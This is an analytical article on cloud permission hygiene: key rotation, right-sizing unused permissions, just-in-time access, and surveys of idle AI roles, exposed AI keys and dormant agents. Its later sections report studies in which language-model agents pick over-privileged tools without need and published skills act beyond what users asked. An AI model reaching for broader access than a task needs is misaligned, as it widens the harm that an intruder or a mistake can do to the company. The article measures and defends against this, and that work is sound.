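The chance that a leaked key still works is 99% after a day, 67% after a month, and zero after three months. Rotation therefore protects well against someone who finds a key in an old code repository a year later, but very poorly against a thief who uses it the same afternoon. Automated tools that search for leaked keys make quick theft more likely.

Datadog has seen attackers use a stolen AWS key to create a temporary sign-in link for the console, which can keep them in the account after the victim disables the key. Until the victim disables it, the thief has all of the user's permissions. A replacement key carries the same permissions, so anyone who steals it gets them too.

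Rotation is also continual work. A company that rotates 100 keys every 90 days makes about 400 replacements a year, and each can break a program if someone misses a copy of the old key. In 2022 Datadog called this "highly challenging, especially at scale". By 2024 it had largely given up on rotation. The press release from Datadog (2024) quotes Andrew Krug, its head of security advocacy, as saying it is "unrealistic to expect that long-lived credentials can be securely managed". Datadog sells software that finds such credentials, but its figures support him. Over half of AWS users with keys have one older than a year, which could not be true if most companies rotated their keys every 90 days.

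Rotating an unused key makes little sense. It disables any old copies, but it also creates a new working key that nobody needs and makes the user look well managed in the statistics. Deleting the key takes less work and leaves no key to steal. If over half of the AWS users with year-old keys have abandoned them, this applies to a large part of the backlog of old keys.

Keys that are still in use take more effort to remove, because someone has to give the program another way to sign in, usually a role or its equivalent on the other clouds. The company does this once for each program, but it would have to keep rotating the key for as long as the program runs.

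| What the company does | How long a stolen copy works | What a thief can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the key alone | Until someone disables it | Everything the identity may do |
| Rotates the key every 90 days | At most 90 days | The same |
| Replaces the key with a role | Minutes to hours | The same |
| Deletes an unused key | Not at all | Nothing |
| Keeps the key but cuts its permissions | Until someone disables it | Less |

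Companies can also prevent anyone from creating new access keys. Datadog suggests doing this with an organisation-wide AWS policy, and Google Cloud has a similar setting. The ban also prevents ordinary key rotation, so a company that introduces it needs either a plan to remove its existing keys or a list of exceptions.

Replacing a key with a role leaves the third column of the table unchanged. The EC2 virtual machines that Datadog counted get temporary credentials through roles, yet over 18% of them were still over-privileged in 2024. Malware has also adapted to temporary credentials. Shai-Hulud, a family of malicious software packages, collects them from the metadata service along with stored keys. On AWS, a stricter version of that service makes some thefts much harder. Only 32% of EC2 instances enforced it in 2024, although 70% had used only the stricter version for two weeks and could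 have switched off the old one without disruption.

Some keys will remain because some programs outside the cloud have no other way to sign in. The company can still rotate these keys, which is better than nothing, and restrict where they work, for example by having a storage bucket refuse requests from outside the company's network. Datadog found restrictions of this general kind in 55% of AWS organisations in 2026, up from 40% a year earlier, but an organisation counts even if only one bucket has such a rule. Only 2.3% used organisation-wide service control policies to apply them. A thief inside the permitted network can still use every permission the key carries.

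## Whether unused permissions can be removed safely

When a program still needs its credential, the only way to reduce what a thief could do with a stolen copy is to cut the program's permissions. Right-sizing means cutting an identity's permissions to those its recorded activity suggests it needs. AWS and Google Cloud both offer tools for this, and researchers have tested similar methods on real logs. The simplest methods are based on the assumption that a program doesn't need the permissions it hasn't used. This is true of most unused permissions, but programs need a few of them once a year or only in an emergency.

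### Surplus permissions and failed calls

*Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies* (Sanders and Yue, 2019) treats a policy as a prediction of which permissions an identity will need. The policy can be wrong by granting a permission the identity doesn't use (over-privilege) or by denying one it tries to use (under-privilege). A fair test has to count both errors, because a policy can avoid all under-privilege by allowing everything, or all over-privilege by allowing nothing.

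Suppose a company's order database runs under a role with 200 permissions. The role uses six of them every day and two more only in a yearly recovery test, when it restores the database from a snapshot and redirects applications to the restored copy. The company writes one new policy from the last 90 days of logs and another from the last 400, each granting exactly the permissions that appear in its logs. The 90-day window misses the test about three times out of four.

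| Policy | Permissions held | Never needed | Needed only for recovery | Calls that fail in a recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 192 | 2 | None |
| From 90 days of logs, without the test | 6 | 0 | 0 | Both |
| From 90 days of logs, with the test | 8 | 0 | 2 | None |
| From 400 days of logs | 8 | 0 | 2 | None |

Sanders and Yue note that the risk from an unnecessary permission grows the longer it exists. We can therefore measure surplus in permission-days, the number of idle permissions multiplied by the days they lie idle. If the test takes one day, the totals for a year are

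*original policy: 192 × 365 + 2 × 364 = 70,808*

*400-day policy: 2 × 364 = 728*

*90-day policy without the test: 0*

The 400-day policy removes 99% of the idle permission-days and causes no failed calls. The 90-day policy also removes the last 1%, but then the recovery fails. Counting permission-days treats all permissions as equally dangerous, but permission to redirect every application to another database is probably more dangerous than most of the 192.

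The recovery would also fail twice. It would stop at the first denied call, and once an engineer added the permission to restore a snapshot, it would run until the redirection and stop again. This would waste an afternoon in a test, but in a real outage the company couldn't take orders in the meantime.

If a company removes permissions that a yearly job needs, it may not notice for months. Sonrai Security's *Is AWS Access Analyzer a Solution for Unused Identities?* calls unused permissions "scary to change" for this reason. Sonrai, which sells a competing product, claims that most organisations disable an unused identity, wait a week, then delete it. A week is long enough to show that a nightly job still needs the identity, but it has only a 2% chance (7 ÷ 365) of including a yearly job's run.

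### How AWS proposes a smaller policy

AWS's tool for reviewing permissions, IAM Access Analyzer, can look for unused access under existing policies or write a new policy from the logs.

To find unused access, an administrator creates an analyser for one AWS account or a whole organisation and chooses the observation window, which is 90 days by default. The analyser then monitors all roles and users. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, it reports inactive roles, unused keys and passwords, and unused permissions. When the feature was new, the software news site InfoQ (2023) reported that it could detect unused access to any AWS service as a whole, and to individual actions in 200 services.

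The console offers links for deleting idle roles and keys. For an active role with unused permissions, the tool recommends a smaller policy that, according to AWS, keeps the resource limits and conditions of the old one. For example, if a role could perform ten actions on one storage bucket and used four, the new policy would allow only those four actions on that bucket.

AWS's Security Hub, which collects security findings in one place, includes the same analysis. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* says the analysis uses a 90-day window that customers can't change. Security Hub will therefore report our database role's two recovery permissions as unused for most of the year.

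An engineer gives the policy generator a role, a log and a period, and it lists what the role did. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* limits the period to 90 days. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer quotas* also sets a limit of 100,000 log files and 25 GB of data, so a company that produces 2,000 log files a day can analyse only 50 days at a time. The generator could identify individual actions in over 200 services by November 2023, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation now extends coverage* (2023). For other services, it names only the service, and the engineer has to fill in the actions.

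The generator also doesn't identify individual operations on data, even if the company has paid to log them. For our backup job, it could list the three snapshot actions, but for S3 it would show only that the job used the service. AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* tells users to review the generated policy and warns that it may lack required actions. If the engineer forgets to add the permission to write objects, the next backup fails. An engineer in a hurry might write "s3:*" instead, which would restore many of the unused permissions.

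The search for unused access probably makes the opposite error with the same three permissions. It reports only actions whose last use AWS tracks, and AWS doesn't track operations on data. If the job stopped using S3 objects but still used S3 in other ways, the tool would presumably leave those permissions in place. That is safer for the backup, but a thief could still use the permissions.

### How Google Cloud predicts later needs

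According to Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations*, the IAM recommender compares the permissions in a role with those its holder has used in the last 90 days. By default, it makes no recommendations until it has 90 days of data. Customers can shorten the wait to 30 or 60 days for roles granted on a project, but Google Cloud warns that this might make the recommendations less accurate. They can't extend the window beyond 90 days, so neither this tool nor AWS's policy generator can produce the 400-day policy in our example.

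The recommender appears to cover operations on data better than AWS's generator does. In one of Google Cloud's examples, it records that a service account created, read, listed and deleted storage objects. But it can overstate use, because when a program checks with Google Cloud whether it holds certain permissions, the recommender counts them all as used.

The recommender analyses roles granted on organisations, folders, projects, storage buckets and BigQuery datasets. It skips any role granted with a condition and does not cover separate permission systems, such as the one inside a Kubernetes cluster. Recommendations for the broad Owner, Editor and Viewer roles are free, but customers must pay for recommendations on narrower roles.

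If the holder needs nothing in a role, the tool suggests revoking the role. Otherwise, it looks for one or more smaller roles that cover the holder's needs, either ready-made or already written by the customer. It can also propose a new custom role with just the recommended permissions, but only for roles granted on a project. It stops proposing new custom roles once a project has 25 of them or the organisation has 100. An administrator has to approve every change.

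A custom role leaves the fewest unused permissions, but the customer has to maintain it, whereas Google Cloud maintains the ready-made roles, which usually leave more. Those extra permissions can prevent a failure by chance. For example, if the smallest ready-made role for our database includes both recovery permissions, a recovery will work even though the tool never recorded one.

Google Cloud also tries to predict which permissions the holder will need later. *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender* (Wang and Yadav, 2019) explains that 90 days of use may not show every permission needed, because someone may be on holiday or a scheduled job may run only rarely. Wang and Yadav trained a model on which permissions people use together and which appear together in ready-made roles. For example, if many users of permissions A and B also use C, the model suggests C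 for someone who has used only A and B. The model also compares permission names, so it treats reading a dataset and listing its tables as closely related. The recommender adds the predicted permissions to the used ones and looks for the least permissive role or roles that cover both.

In Google Cloud's example, a service account has the Editor role, which includes 5,069 permissions, and has used four of them. The model adds a fifth permission, for reading information about the project, and the tool recommends a role for managing storage objects. The example is an illustration, not a measurement of customers' accounts.

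The model could help with our database role if many other customers restore snapshots with similar roles. But to protect customers' privacy, Google Cloud removes usage patterns that aren't common enough across customers before it trains the model. The training data may therefore lack unusual recovery procedures, which are the kind of permission use a 90-day log is most likely to miss. Wang and Yadav don't report how many of the permissions people later needed were predicted by the model, or how many unneeded ones it added.

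### What the academic studies tested

AWS and Google Cloud do not appear to have published what share of granted permissions their customers use. Academic studies have examined far fewer identities, but they report more about their methods and errors.

*Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (Sanders and Yue, 2018) compared three ways of deriving policies from 5.2 million AWS log entries. The simplest grants each identity the permissions it used during the observation window. The other two are more elaborate, and Sanders and Yue's 2020 patent application, *Assigning Privileges In An Access Control System*, describes methods of the same kinds. One groups identities that behave alike and grants each member every permission that any member used. The other trains a decision tree to predict whether an identity will need each permission, from features such as the day of the week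 and whether the action reads, creates or deletes something. In 2019, Sanders and Yue wrote that the simplest method had performed "quite well" against the others when they gave equal weight to granting unneeded permissions and withholding needed ones.

Grouping similar identities can make up for a short observation window. Suppose a company has ten database roles, each with its own yearly recovery test on a random date. A 90-day window has a 75% chance of missing any given test, but only about a 6% chance of missing all ten. If the method groups the ten roles together, one test in the window is enough for all of them to keep their recovery permissions. But grouping also spreads one role's unnecessary permissions to the others.

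The patent application also gives a way to weigh the two errors. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the identity then uses, and recall is the share of the permissions it tries to use that the policy grants. The usual formula for combining them is

*F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)*

A higher β gives more weight to recall, and so to avoiding failed calls. We can score the two policies for the database role in each quarter of a year and average the results. One of the four quarters contains the recovery test.

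| Policy | Three ordinary quarters | Quarter with the recovery | Average F, β = 1 | Average F, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 90 days, without the test | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 75% | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| From 400 days | Precision 75%, recall 100% | Precision 100%, recall 100% | 0.893 | 0.953 |

With equal weights, the 90-day policy scores better even though it breaks the recovery. With β = 2, the 400-day policy scores slightly better. The logs can't determine the right value of β, because it depends on how much a failed recovery would harm the company compared with the risk from two idle permissions.

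Sanders and Yue (2019) used 4.7 million log events from 38 users at a software company over 16 months. Their method finds frequent patterns in the log and turns them into rules. A rule might allow one user to start machines only in a certain region. The algorithm scores each candidate rule by how many log entries it covers and how much else it would allow. It adds the best rule to the policy, then repeats until the policy covers the whole log. Sanders and Yue then tested each policy on events from the period immediately after the observation window.

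The researchers scored policies by the area under a curve that plots correctly allowed calls against unnecessary grants, where 1 is perfect. Their rules scored 0.997, compared with 0.927 for policies that listed only the permissions each user had used. With 30 days of logs, the rules correctly allowed more calls than the lists did with 120 days. At least for common activity, a better way of analysing logs can therefore help more than collecting longer ones.

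The results are less reassuring for rare activity, because the study counts every call when it measures under-privilege. Suppose our database role makes 1,000 ordinary calls a day and two in the yearly recovery. The policy that breaks the recovery would still allow 365,000 of 365,002 calls over the year, or 99.9995%. A small error rate can also mean that a policy allows far more than users need. At one setting, the rules allowed about 5% of what the users did not do. There were some 510 million possible combinations of user, action, location and other details, so the rules allowed about 25 million unnecessary ones.

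Sanders and Yue also excluded all events from workload identities because these were "very consistent", which made it easy to derive good policies for them. That is plausible for a program that does the same work every night, but they give no error rates for such policies. They may not have considered yearly jobs, which could appear only once or twice even in 16 months of logs.

*Automatically Reducing Privilege for Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Ding and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing workload identities. The researchers, most of them at AWS, took 11 roles from four accounts that colleagues had volunteered. They collected three months of logs and had their tool find the tightest version of each policy that still allowed every recorded request. The tool keeps the old policy's structure so an engineer can check the changes. It also narrows the resources each policy covers,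 which reduces a kind of excess that the usage ratio doesn't measure. If a role has only used files in one folder, for example, the new policy might allow everything in that folder but nothing elsewhere.

On average, the tool removed 76% of the actions from each role. The smallest cut was from seven actions to four, and the largest was from 235 to two. Together, the 11 roles went from 1,278 actions to 67, so they had used at most about 5% of the actions they held. This usage figure comes from 11 volunteered roles inside AWS, so it is weak evidence of how much AWS customers use their permissions.

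To test whether the smaller policies would cause failures, D'Antoni and colleagues built them from only the first part of each log. Six of the 11 policies built from the first 5% of requests allowed every request in the full log. For one role, the policy built from the first 10% allowed only 62% of all requests. The roles that needed more data created or filled resources early in the log and deleted or moved them later, so the early requests did not include those later actions. All 11 policies built from the first 50% allowed every request.

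This is good evidence that right-sizing works for daily and weekly tasks, but the logs covered only three months. If requests came at a steady rate, the second half of the logs covered about six weeks, so a yearly task had roughly a one in eight chance of running in that time.

In a second experiment, D'Antoni and colleagues started from the actions that AWS's analyser had found unused over 180 days. For each role, they added a rule denying those actions and left the old policy in place. The first version of the tool summarised the unused actions with a single pattern. The actions came from different services and their names had nothing in common, so the pattern was a lone asterisk, which would have denied everything. A more precise version removed 57% of the actions on average across six roles. A deny rule is easy to reverse. If the recovery fails, an engineer can restore every permission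 at once by deleting the rule, provided somebody still has the right to change the policy.

Logs can also lead to a policy that is too permissive, because a program may have used a permission it didn't need. D'Antoni and colleagues assume that nobody made malicious requests during the observation window. If an intruder had been using the role to copy files during the 90 days, a policy built from the role's log would allow the intruder to continue.

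### Permissions that are meant to lie idle

Some permissions are rarely used but important when they are needed, such as permission to restore a database. A retailer might need to start extra machines only in the weeks before Christmas. A company that removes every unused permission will improve its usage statistics but may find it harder to recover from a disaster.

Companies can plan for the cases they know about by holding the recovery test during the observation window, so that its calls appear in the log, or by marking the recovery permissions as exceptions before removing the rest. Both approaches avoid the failed calls but leave the two permissions in place all year.

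Just-in-time access is meant to avoid both errors. The company moves the two permissions to a separate recovery role that nobody can normally use. When a recovery is due, an engineer or program requests the role, someone approves the request, and the system issues credentials that expire after, say, four hours. The permissions are available for 2 × 4 = 8 permission-hours a year, compared with 2 × 8,760 = 17,520 if the database role held them all the time. Someone who steals the database role's credential on an ordinary day can't restore or redirect anything.

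This works well for a scheduled test with an engineer present, but less well for unattended software. If the database fails at 3 a.m. and has to switch to a copy within a minute, there is no time to wake anyone for approval. A program could approve every request from the database role, but then an intruder who controls that role gets the permissions too, as with the backup job's separate recovery role. Automatic approval adds real protection only if it also depends on something outside the role's control, such as an alarm from a separate monitoring system.

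The approval system also needs broad rights. If 50 roles each have two emergency permissions, the system must always be able to grant all 100, and so can an intruder who takes it over. The company has moved its standing permissions to a single identity rather than eliminating them, and that identity needs better protection than any of the 50 roles. One well-guarded system may still be safer than 50 ordinary roles.

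Just-in-time access also requires someone to know which permissions to prepare. If the company has never rehearsed a recovery, its recovery role may lack permissions too, and the engineers will discover each missing one only when a call fails. Reading the recovery script can help if they know which permissions each call needs. *Least-Privilege Calls to Amazon Web Services* (Gill, Dietl and Tripunitara, 2022) studies least privilege for such calls. But a script covers only the emergencies that its writers foresaw. Agents' needs are also hard to foresee because they vary from task to task.

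The most serious failure occurs when the emergency disables the approval system. If an outage takes down the login service, engineers can't sign in to request the permissions they need to repair it. Companies can prepare for this with an emergency administrator account that doesn't depend on the login service. They should keep its credentials offline, set an alarm for any use and test it regularly. Between tests, the account can easily go unused for more than 90 days, which would make it both an administrator and dormant by Microsoft's definitions.

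## Measurements of AI service roles, AI keys and dormant agents

An agent is a program that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools or cloud interfaces. Suppose our online shop builds one to answer customers' questions about their orders. The agent needs a credential for the service that runs the model, and a role that lets it read the order database. Measuring its permissions gap requires comparing what the role allows with what the agent has done.

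Nobody appears to have published that comparison for agents in use at many companies. Security companies have counted roles, keys and idle agents, while academic researchers have mostly tested agents in laboratories or analysed the code of their tools.

### Roles that AWS's AI services can assume

Tenable (2026) scanned cloud environments between April and October 2025 and continued collecting some AI data until December. It looked at the AWS services SageMaker, which customers use to build and train their own models, and Bedrock, which offers ready-made models and can run agents. Both services act in a customer's account by assuming a role whose trust policy names them. An agent that runs under a role with permission to delete databases can delete them too.

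Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) found that 18% of organisations had roles that AWS's AI services could assume and that had critical or high excess permissions. The excess was critical in 13% of organisations, which Tenable describes as administrator rights or a way to gain them. Tenable's press release says that 18% of organisations gave AI services "administrative permissions", which seems to overstate the result by five percentage points.

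It is also unclear whether the 18% refers to all organisations or only to those that use AWS's AI services. Among Datadog's customers on AWS, 13% used AWS's hosted AI services in September 2025. If Tenable's customers were similar and the 18% refers to all organisations, more of them had risky AI roles than used hosted AI. SageMaker could explain some of the difference, and so could roles left behind by organisations that tried a service and stopped.

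Abandoned roles seem to be common. Tenable found that 73% of SageMaker roles and 70% of roles for Bedrock agents were inactive. These are default execution roles, under which the services normally run a customer's work. Tenable defines dormancy elsewhere in its report as 90 days without use, and presumably did so here.

The average usage ratio for SageMaker roles therefore can't be above 27%, even if every active role used all its permissions. It is probably far lower, but Tenable's figures don't allow a better estimate.

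Tenable describes the abandoned roles as privileges "waiting to be claimed" by an intruder. A role has no permanent key to steal, so the intruder would first need some access to the account, as well as permission to start a notebook or an agent and assign it the role. They could then use an abandoned role as easily as an active one, and the abandoned role's owner would probably be slower to notice.

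Default settings contribute to the excess on Google Cloud too. Tenable (2025) examined notebooks, which are interactive workspaces for running code, in Google Cloud's AI service Vertex AI. Of the organisations that had set them up, 77% had at least one notebook running under the over-privileged default service account. AI notebooks may still be no worse configured than ordinary Google Cloud virtual machines, a third of which Datadog found to be over-privileged through the same account. If each notebook had a one-in-three chance of using that account, independently of the others, an organisation with four notebooks would have an 80% chance of having at least one that did (1 − (2/3)⁴).

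Tenable found that 91% of organisations using SageMaker had a notebook with root access. Root access gives a user full control of the notebook's machine, but it doesn't add any permissions in the cloud account.

### Are 52% of identities over-privileged, or 52% of organisations?

It is also unclear whether Tenable's figures for non-human identities (52%) and people (37%) are shares of identities or of organisations. In its blog post, Tenable says that 52% of non-human identities hold critical excess permissions, but in the report it gives 52% as the share of organisations that have such identities. Brinton Taylor, a marketing manager at Tenable, also described it as a share of organisations in an Information Security Buzz article.

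Neither version fits well with Tenable's 2024 results, in which 5% of non-human identities and 35% of human identities on AWS had critically excessive permissions. If the new figures are shares of identities, the non-human share rose tenfold while the human share barely changed. If they are shares of organisations, 52% is surprisingly low. At the 2024 rate, an organisation with 100 non-human identities would almost certainly have at least one with critically excessive permissions (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%), unless the identities with such permissions were concentrated in a few organisations. The 2026 figures may also cover clouds other than AWS, which would make the comparison less exact.

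The choice of unit could reverse the ranking. If the percentages count organisations, and risky identities occur independently, the average numbers of risky identities per organisation are

*software: −ln(1 − 0.52) = 0.73*

*people: −ln(1 − 0.37) = 0.46*

An average organisation would then have 1.6 times as many risky software identities as risky people. If it had more than 1.6 software identities for each person, as most organisations probably do, a person would be more likely than a software identity to be risky. Tenable's data would then be consistent with Sysdig's 2026 finding that people are the riskier group.

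The 37% is a little suspicious because Tenable gives the same number, under a chart in the blog post, as the share of over-privileged non-human identities that are inactive. The match may be a coincidence, or someone may have copied the wrong figure. For people and software together, Tenable reports that 49% of identities with critical excess had gone unused for 90 days.

In either form, the 52% covers all kinds of software, including scripts such as our backup job. Tenable mentions agents as one possible user of these identities, but the figure does not measure agents specifically.

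### Keys to hosted models

The shop's agent sends each customer's question to a language model and may use a long-lived key for this. A key made for this purpose lets its holder send requests to the provider's models, and the provider bills the company for them. It doesn't let the holder read the order database or start a virtual machine, unless someone has given the identity behind it other permissions. An administrator's ordinary AWS access key gives its holder access to the whole account.

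Datadog points out that thieves still want the narrower keys. Thieves can resell access to the models or train a new model on the models' answers, which is called distillation, while the victim pays for every request.

Datadog measured the use of hosted AI services and their keys in September 2026. The last column below is the product of the two results, assuming the key figures refer to organisations using AI services on that cloud.

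| Cloud | Organisations using hosted AI services, 2025 and 2026 | Long-lived AI keys among those users, 2026 | Implied share of all organisations on that cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 13%, then 21% | 17% use Bedrock API keys | About 4% |
| Google Cloud | 17%, then 23% | Nearly half use Gemini API keys | About 11% |
| Azure | 11%, then 16% | 97% leave the default keys available | About 16% |

On AWS and Google Cloud, Datadog counted organisations that use the keys, while the Azure figure includes organisations that only leave them enabled. Microsoft's Foundry service creates long-lived keys with each new resource, and nearly all customers leave them enabled. Some of those customers may never use the keys, because their programs sign in through managed identities. An unused key is less likely to end up in a code repository, but a developer with access to it can still copy it there.

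Some of the other 83% of organisations may call Bedrock with an ordinary long-lived access key belonging to an IAM user. Datadog's count of Bedrock keys would leave these organisations out, even though their keys may give access to far more than the AI service.

Datadog recommends that programs call models through their own short-lived identities instead. In our example, the company would delete the separate key and give the agent's existing role permission to call the model. Anyone who stole the role's credentials could then use the model as well as the order database. The change is still worthwhile, because the agent needs the role anyway and the company has one less permanent secret to protect.

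Tenable found exposed keys for AI services such as OpenAI and Anthropic in the cloud data resources of 3% of organisations. Neither Tenable's nor Datadog's key counts measure the gap between the permissions a key carries and those that are used. Datadog would count a Bedrock key's owner even if a program used the key every minute and needed all its permissions.

### Agents that no longer run

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* that Arrakis Security analysed thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks for its *2026 Autonomous Agents Threat Report*. The company measured inactivity from each agent's last recorded run. About 76% of enabled agents had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. The 180-day figure must rely on records from before the study, which lasted only 84 days.

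With the 90-day window common in cloud reports, the inactive share would be between 44% and 76%. That is higher than the 40% of workload identities that Microsoft found dormant in its last report, though the samples and definitions differ.

Some agents run only weekly, monthly or quarterly, but these schedules can't explain most of the result. On a random day, an agent that runs every 91 days has a 34% chance of having been idle for more than 60 days (31 ÷ 91). Even if every agent in the study ran quarterly, only about a third would have counted as inactive. None of these schedules would leave a gap of 180 days unless runs were failing.

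Idle agents keep their stored credentials and connections. Pogorelec quotes Tal Baron, the head of Arrakis, as saying that nobody removes anything because "in most companies nobody owns it". Across all the agents examined, 19% had non-expiring keys or tokens in their configuration.

An outsider may be able to use an idle agent without stealing its credentials. Many agents start when a request arrives at a web address, called a webhook. If the agent doesn't check a signature on the request, anyone who knows the address may be able to start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents had such a webhook. A request would start one of these agents with all the access it had when in regular use. An idle role on a virtual machine is harder to exploit because the intruder must first obtain its credentials.

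Arrakis also found that 70% of agents were connected to at least one sensitive service. Its definition of "sensitive" is broad and includes marketing platforms as well as cloud storage. It also found agents with administrator rights, but Pogorelec gives no percentage for them.

Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), an interview about research by the company Token Security, reports that 65.4% of "agentic chatbots" have never been used and that all of these unused agents have working credentials. Because they have no last run, they may be missing from the Arrakis count.

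Both studies measure idle accounts. A study based on runs can miss large numbers of unused permissions in an active agent. If the shop's agent answers questions every day but uses only two of its 50 permissions, Arrakis would count it as active.

An agent may also have access that its own list of permissions doesn't show. Pogorelec describes agents that pass tasks to other agents, which use their own credentials and return the results. If the shop's agent can request a customer's payment history from an accounting agent, it can get that information without any permissions in the accounting system.

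Other agents have no identity of their own. In *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, Markovic (2026) reports that agents built in customer databases and project trackers often run on employees' credentials. The logs may then attribute an agent's actions to the employee, and a report that separates people from software would count the agent's permissions with people's.

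### Which tools agents choose

Researchers can avoid these problems in a laboratory because they decide which tools an agent gets. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested 11 language models on tasks with six available tools, three with low privileges and three with higher privileges. The researchers checked that the low-privilege tools were sufficient for each task, so they could treat any use of a higher-privilege tool as unnecessary.

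*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites the main result that, across 544 scenarios, 6 of the 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases. A model choosing once at random would do so half the time, so a rate just above 30% suggests that a model prefers the safer tools, but not reliably.

*FORTIS* (2026) looks at why models make such choices when nobody is trying to trick them. When asked to act on several items, some models chose a tool that worked across many resources instead of using a narrower one repeatedly. Others chose a more powerful tool because the simpler one lacked an optional feature. FORTIS has five privilege levels but doesn't show them to the models during the test, according to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026). Some of the errors may therefore come from models not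 knowing how powerful a tool is.

These experiments test whether an agent needs the tools it uses. A usage ratio doesn't measure this, and it can even be higher for an agent that makes worse choices. Suppose the shop's agent has one tool for reading a single order and another for exporting the whole order table. If it sometimes exports the table to answer a question about one order, its log will include both tools, so its usage ratio will be 100% and a right-sizing tool would let it keep the export permission. A more careful agent would use only the first tool and have a ratio of 50%.

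### Tools and skills in public collections

Other studies analyse the tools that developers have published. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) examined 2,562 MCP applications and found that functions for controlling the computer or using the network were widespread. The study measured what the tools can reach but did not record what agents do with them.

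*An Empirical Study of MCP Applications* (2026) cites a study by Stein of 177,436 published tools, which comes closer to measuring actual use. Stein found that tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026. But these percentages don't include the permissions agents held and left unused, so they can't be used to calculate what share of their permissions agents used.

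Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions and sometimes scripts for a particular kind of task. *SkillScope* (2026) searched published skills for actions that went beyond what the user had asked for, such as collecting unnecessary data. The category with the most over-privileged skills had 2,211, or 33.55% of all the over-privileged skills found, which implies a total of about 6,590. That category may rank first only because it contains the most skills overall.

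A skill's own list of permissions doesn't reliably show what it can access. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) contrasts skills with phone apps, which typically requested more permissions than they used. The phone's operating system blocked an app from using any permission it hadn't requested, whereas a skill's permission field doesn't restrict the skill at all. If a skill listed two permissions and used five, dividing the number used by the number listed would give a usage ratio of 250%.

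For cloud permissions, even recent papers on agents rely on older figures for other software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites what appears to be Microsoft's 2023 figure of 1%. It also cites a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows over-privileged, but the study covered automated scripts in general, not agents specifically.

| Measurement | What it compares or counts | Permissions gap? |
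|---|---|---|
| Tenable, excess permissions | Organisations or identities with serious excess | Shows that one exists, but not its size |
| Tenable, inactive AI roles | Roles nobody uses | Only for the inactive roles, where it is 100% |
| Datadog, AI keys | Organisations with long-lived keys | No |
| Arrakis, dormant agents | Time since the last run | No |
| *When Lower Privileges Suffice* | Tools used against tools needed | No, and only in a laboratory |
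| *SkillScope* | A skill's actions against the user's task | No |

### What a permissions gap means for an agent

Because an agent's needs vary, *CreepScope* (2026) measures excess at each step of a task. It defines a permission by the tool, operation, resource and scope, so access to two databases counts as two permissions. Its two measures are

*excess now = permissions within reach − permissions this step needs*

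*excess for the rest of the task = permissions within reach − permissions this or any later step needs*

Suppose the shop's agent has 20 permissions and handles a refund in three steps. It reads the order, issues the refund and emails the customer. Each step needs one permission, so the other 19 are excessive at that moment. At the first step, 17 are excessive for the rest of the task. By the last step, 19 are, because the agent no longer needs to read the order or issue the refund. A 90-day log would show three permissions used and 17 unused, regardless of the step.

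*CreepScope* can calculate these figures because the permissions each step needs are known in advance in its simulator. A company would have to work them out from its own records. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

Usage ratios miss some excess access even when every action is recorded. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review, argues that least privilege for agents has to cover the details of each call and the amount of data returned, as well as the choice of tool. If an agent may refund any amount but has only ever refunded €20, it has used its refund permission, so the usage ratio counts none of that permission as excess.

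There may also be more than one smallest set of permissions for a task. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) studied the permissions that Google and Microsoft publish for their services. It found no unique minimum for 3.2% of Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to data in services such as Microsoft 365. In these cases, two grants can each be enough for the task, and the task would fail if anything were removed from either, yet each allows operations that the other doesn't. The size of an agent's excess then depends on which grant the researcher chooses as the minimum. Microsoft's own risk scale doesn't always help with that choice, because a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses for particular kinds of request) can have the same risk level as one that reaches 355.

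## What the measurements share and why their figures differ

Published estimates of the share of permissions in use range from 1% to 10%, and estimates of the share of identities with excess permissions range from 23% to 99%. Much of this variation arises because the reports count different things. The 10% comes from Sysdig's *2023 Cloud-Native Security and Usage Report* (2023), which left out administrators and workload identities, and the 23% comes from Tenable, which counted only serious excess. Tenable's later *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) leads with a share of organisations instead of a share of identities.

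In the table, a study weights by harm if it treats permission to delete a database differently from permission to view a setting.

| Study | Headline figure | Unit counted | Population | Observation window | Dormant identities | Weighted by harm? | Publisher sells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2021 | Over 90% use under 5% of permissions | Identities | Risk assessments, over 150 organisations | Not stated | Presumably included | No | Permissions software |
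| Microsoft, 2023 | 1% used | Permissions | Over 500 risk assessments | 90 days for dormancy | Presumably included | No | Permissions software |
| Microsoft, 2024 | 2% used | Permissions | Customers | 90 days for dormancy | Presumably included | No | Permissions software |
| Sysdig, 2023 | 90% unused | Permissions of non-administrator users | Customers | 90 days | Not stated | No | Cloud security software |
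| Sysdig, 2024 | 98% unused | Permissions | Customers | Not stated | Not stated | No | Cloud security software |
| Sysdig, 2025 | 60% have a risky service account | Organisations | Customers | None | Not stated | Partly, administrators only | Cloud security software |
| Unit 42, 2022 | 99% have excess permissions | Identities | Customers | 60 days | Included | No | Cloud security software |
| Tenable, 2024 | 23% have serious excess | Identities | Customers | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Cloud security software |
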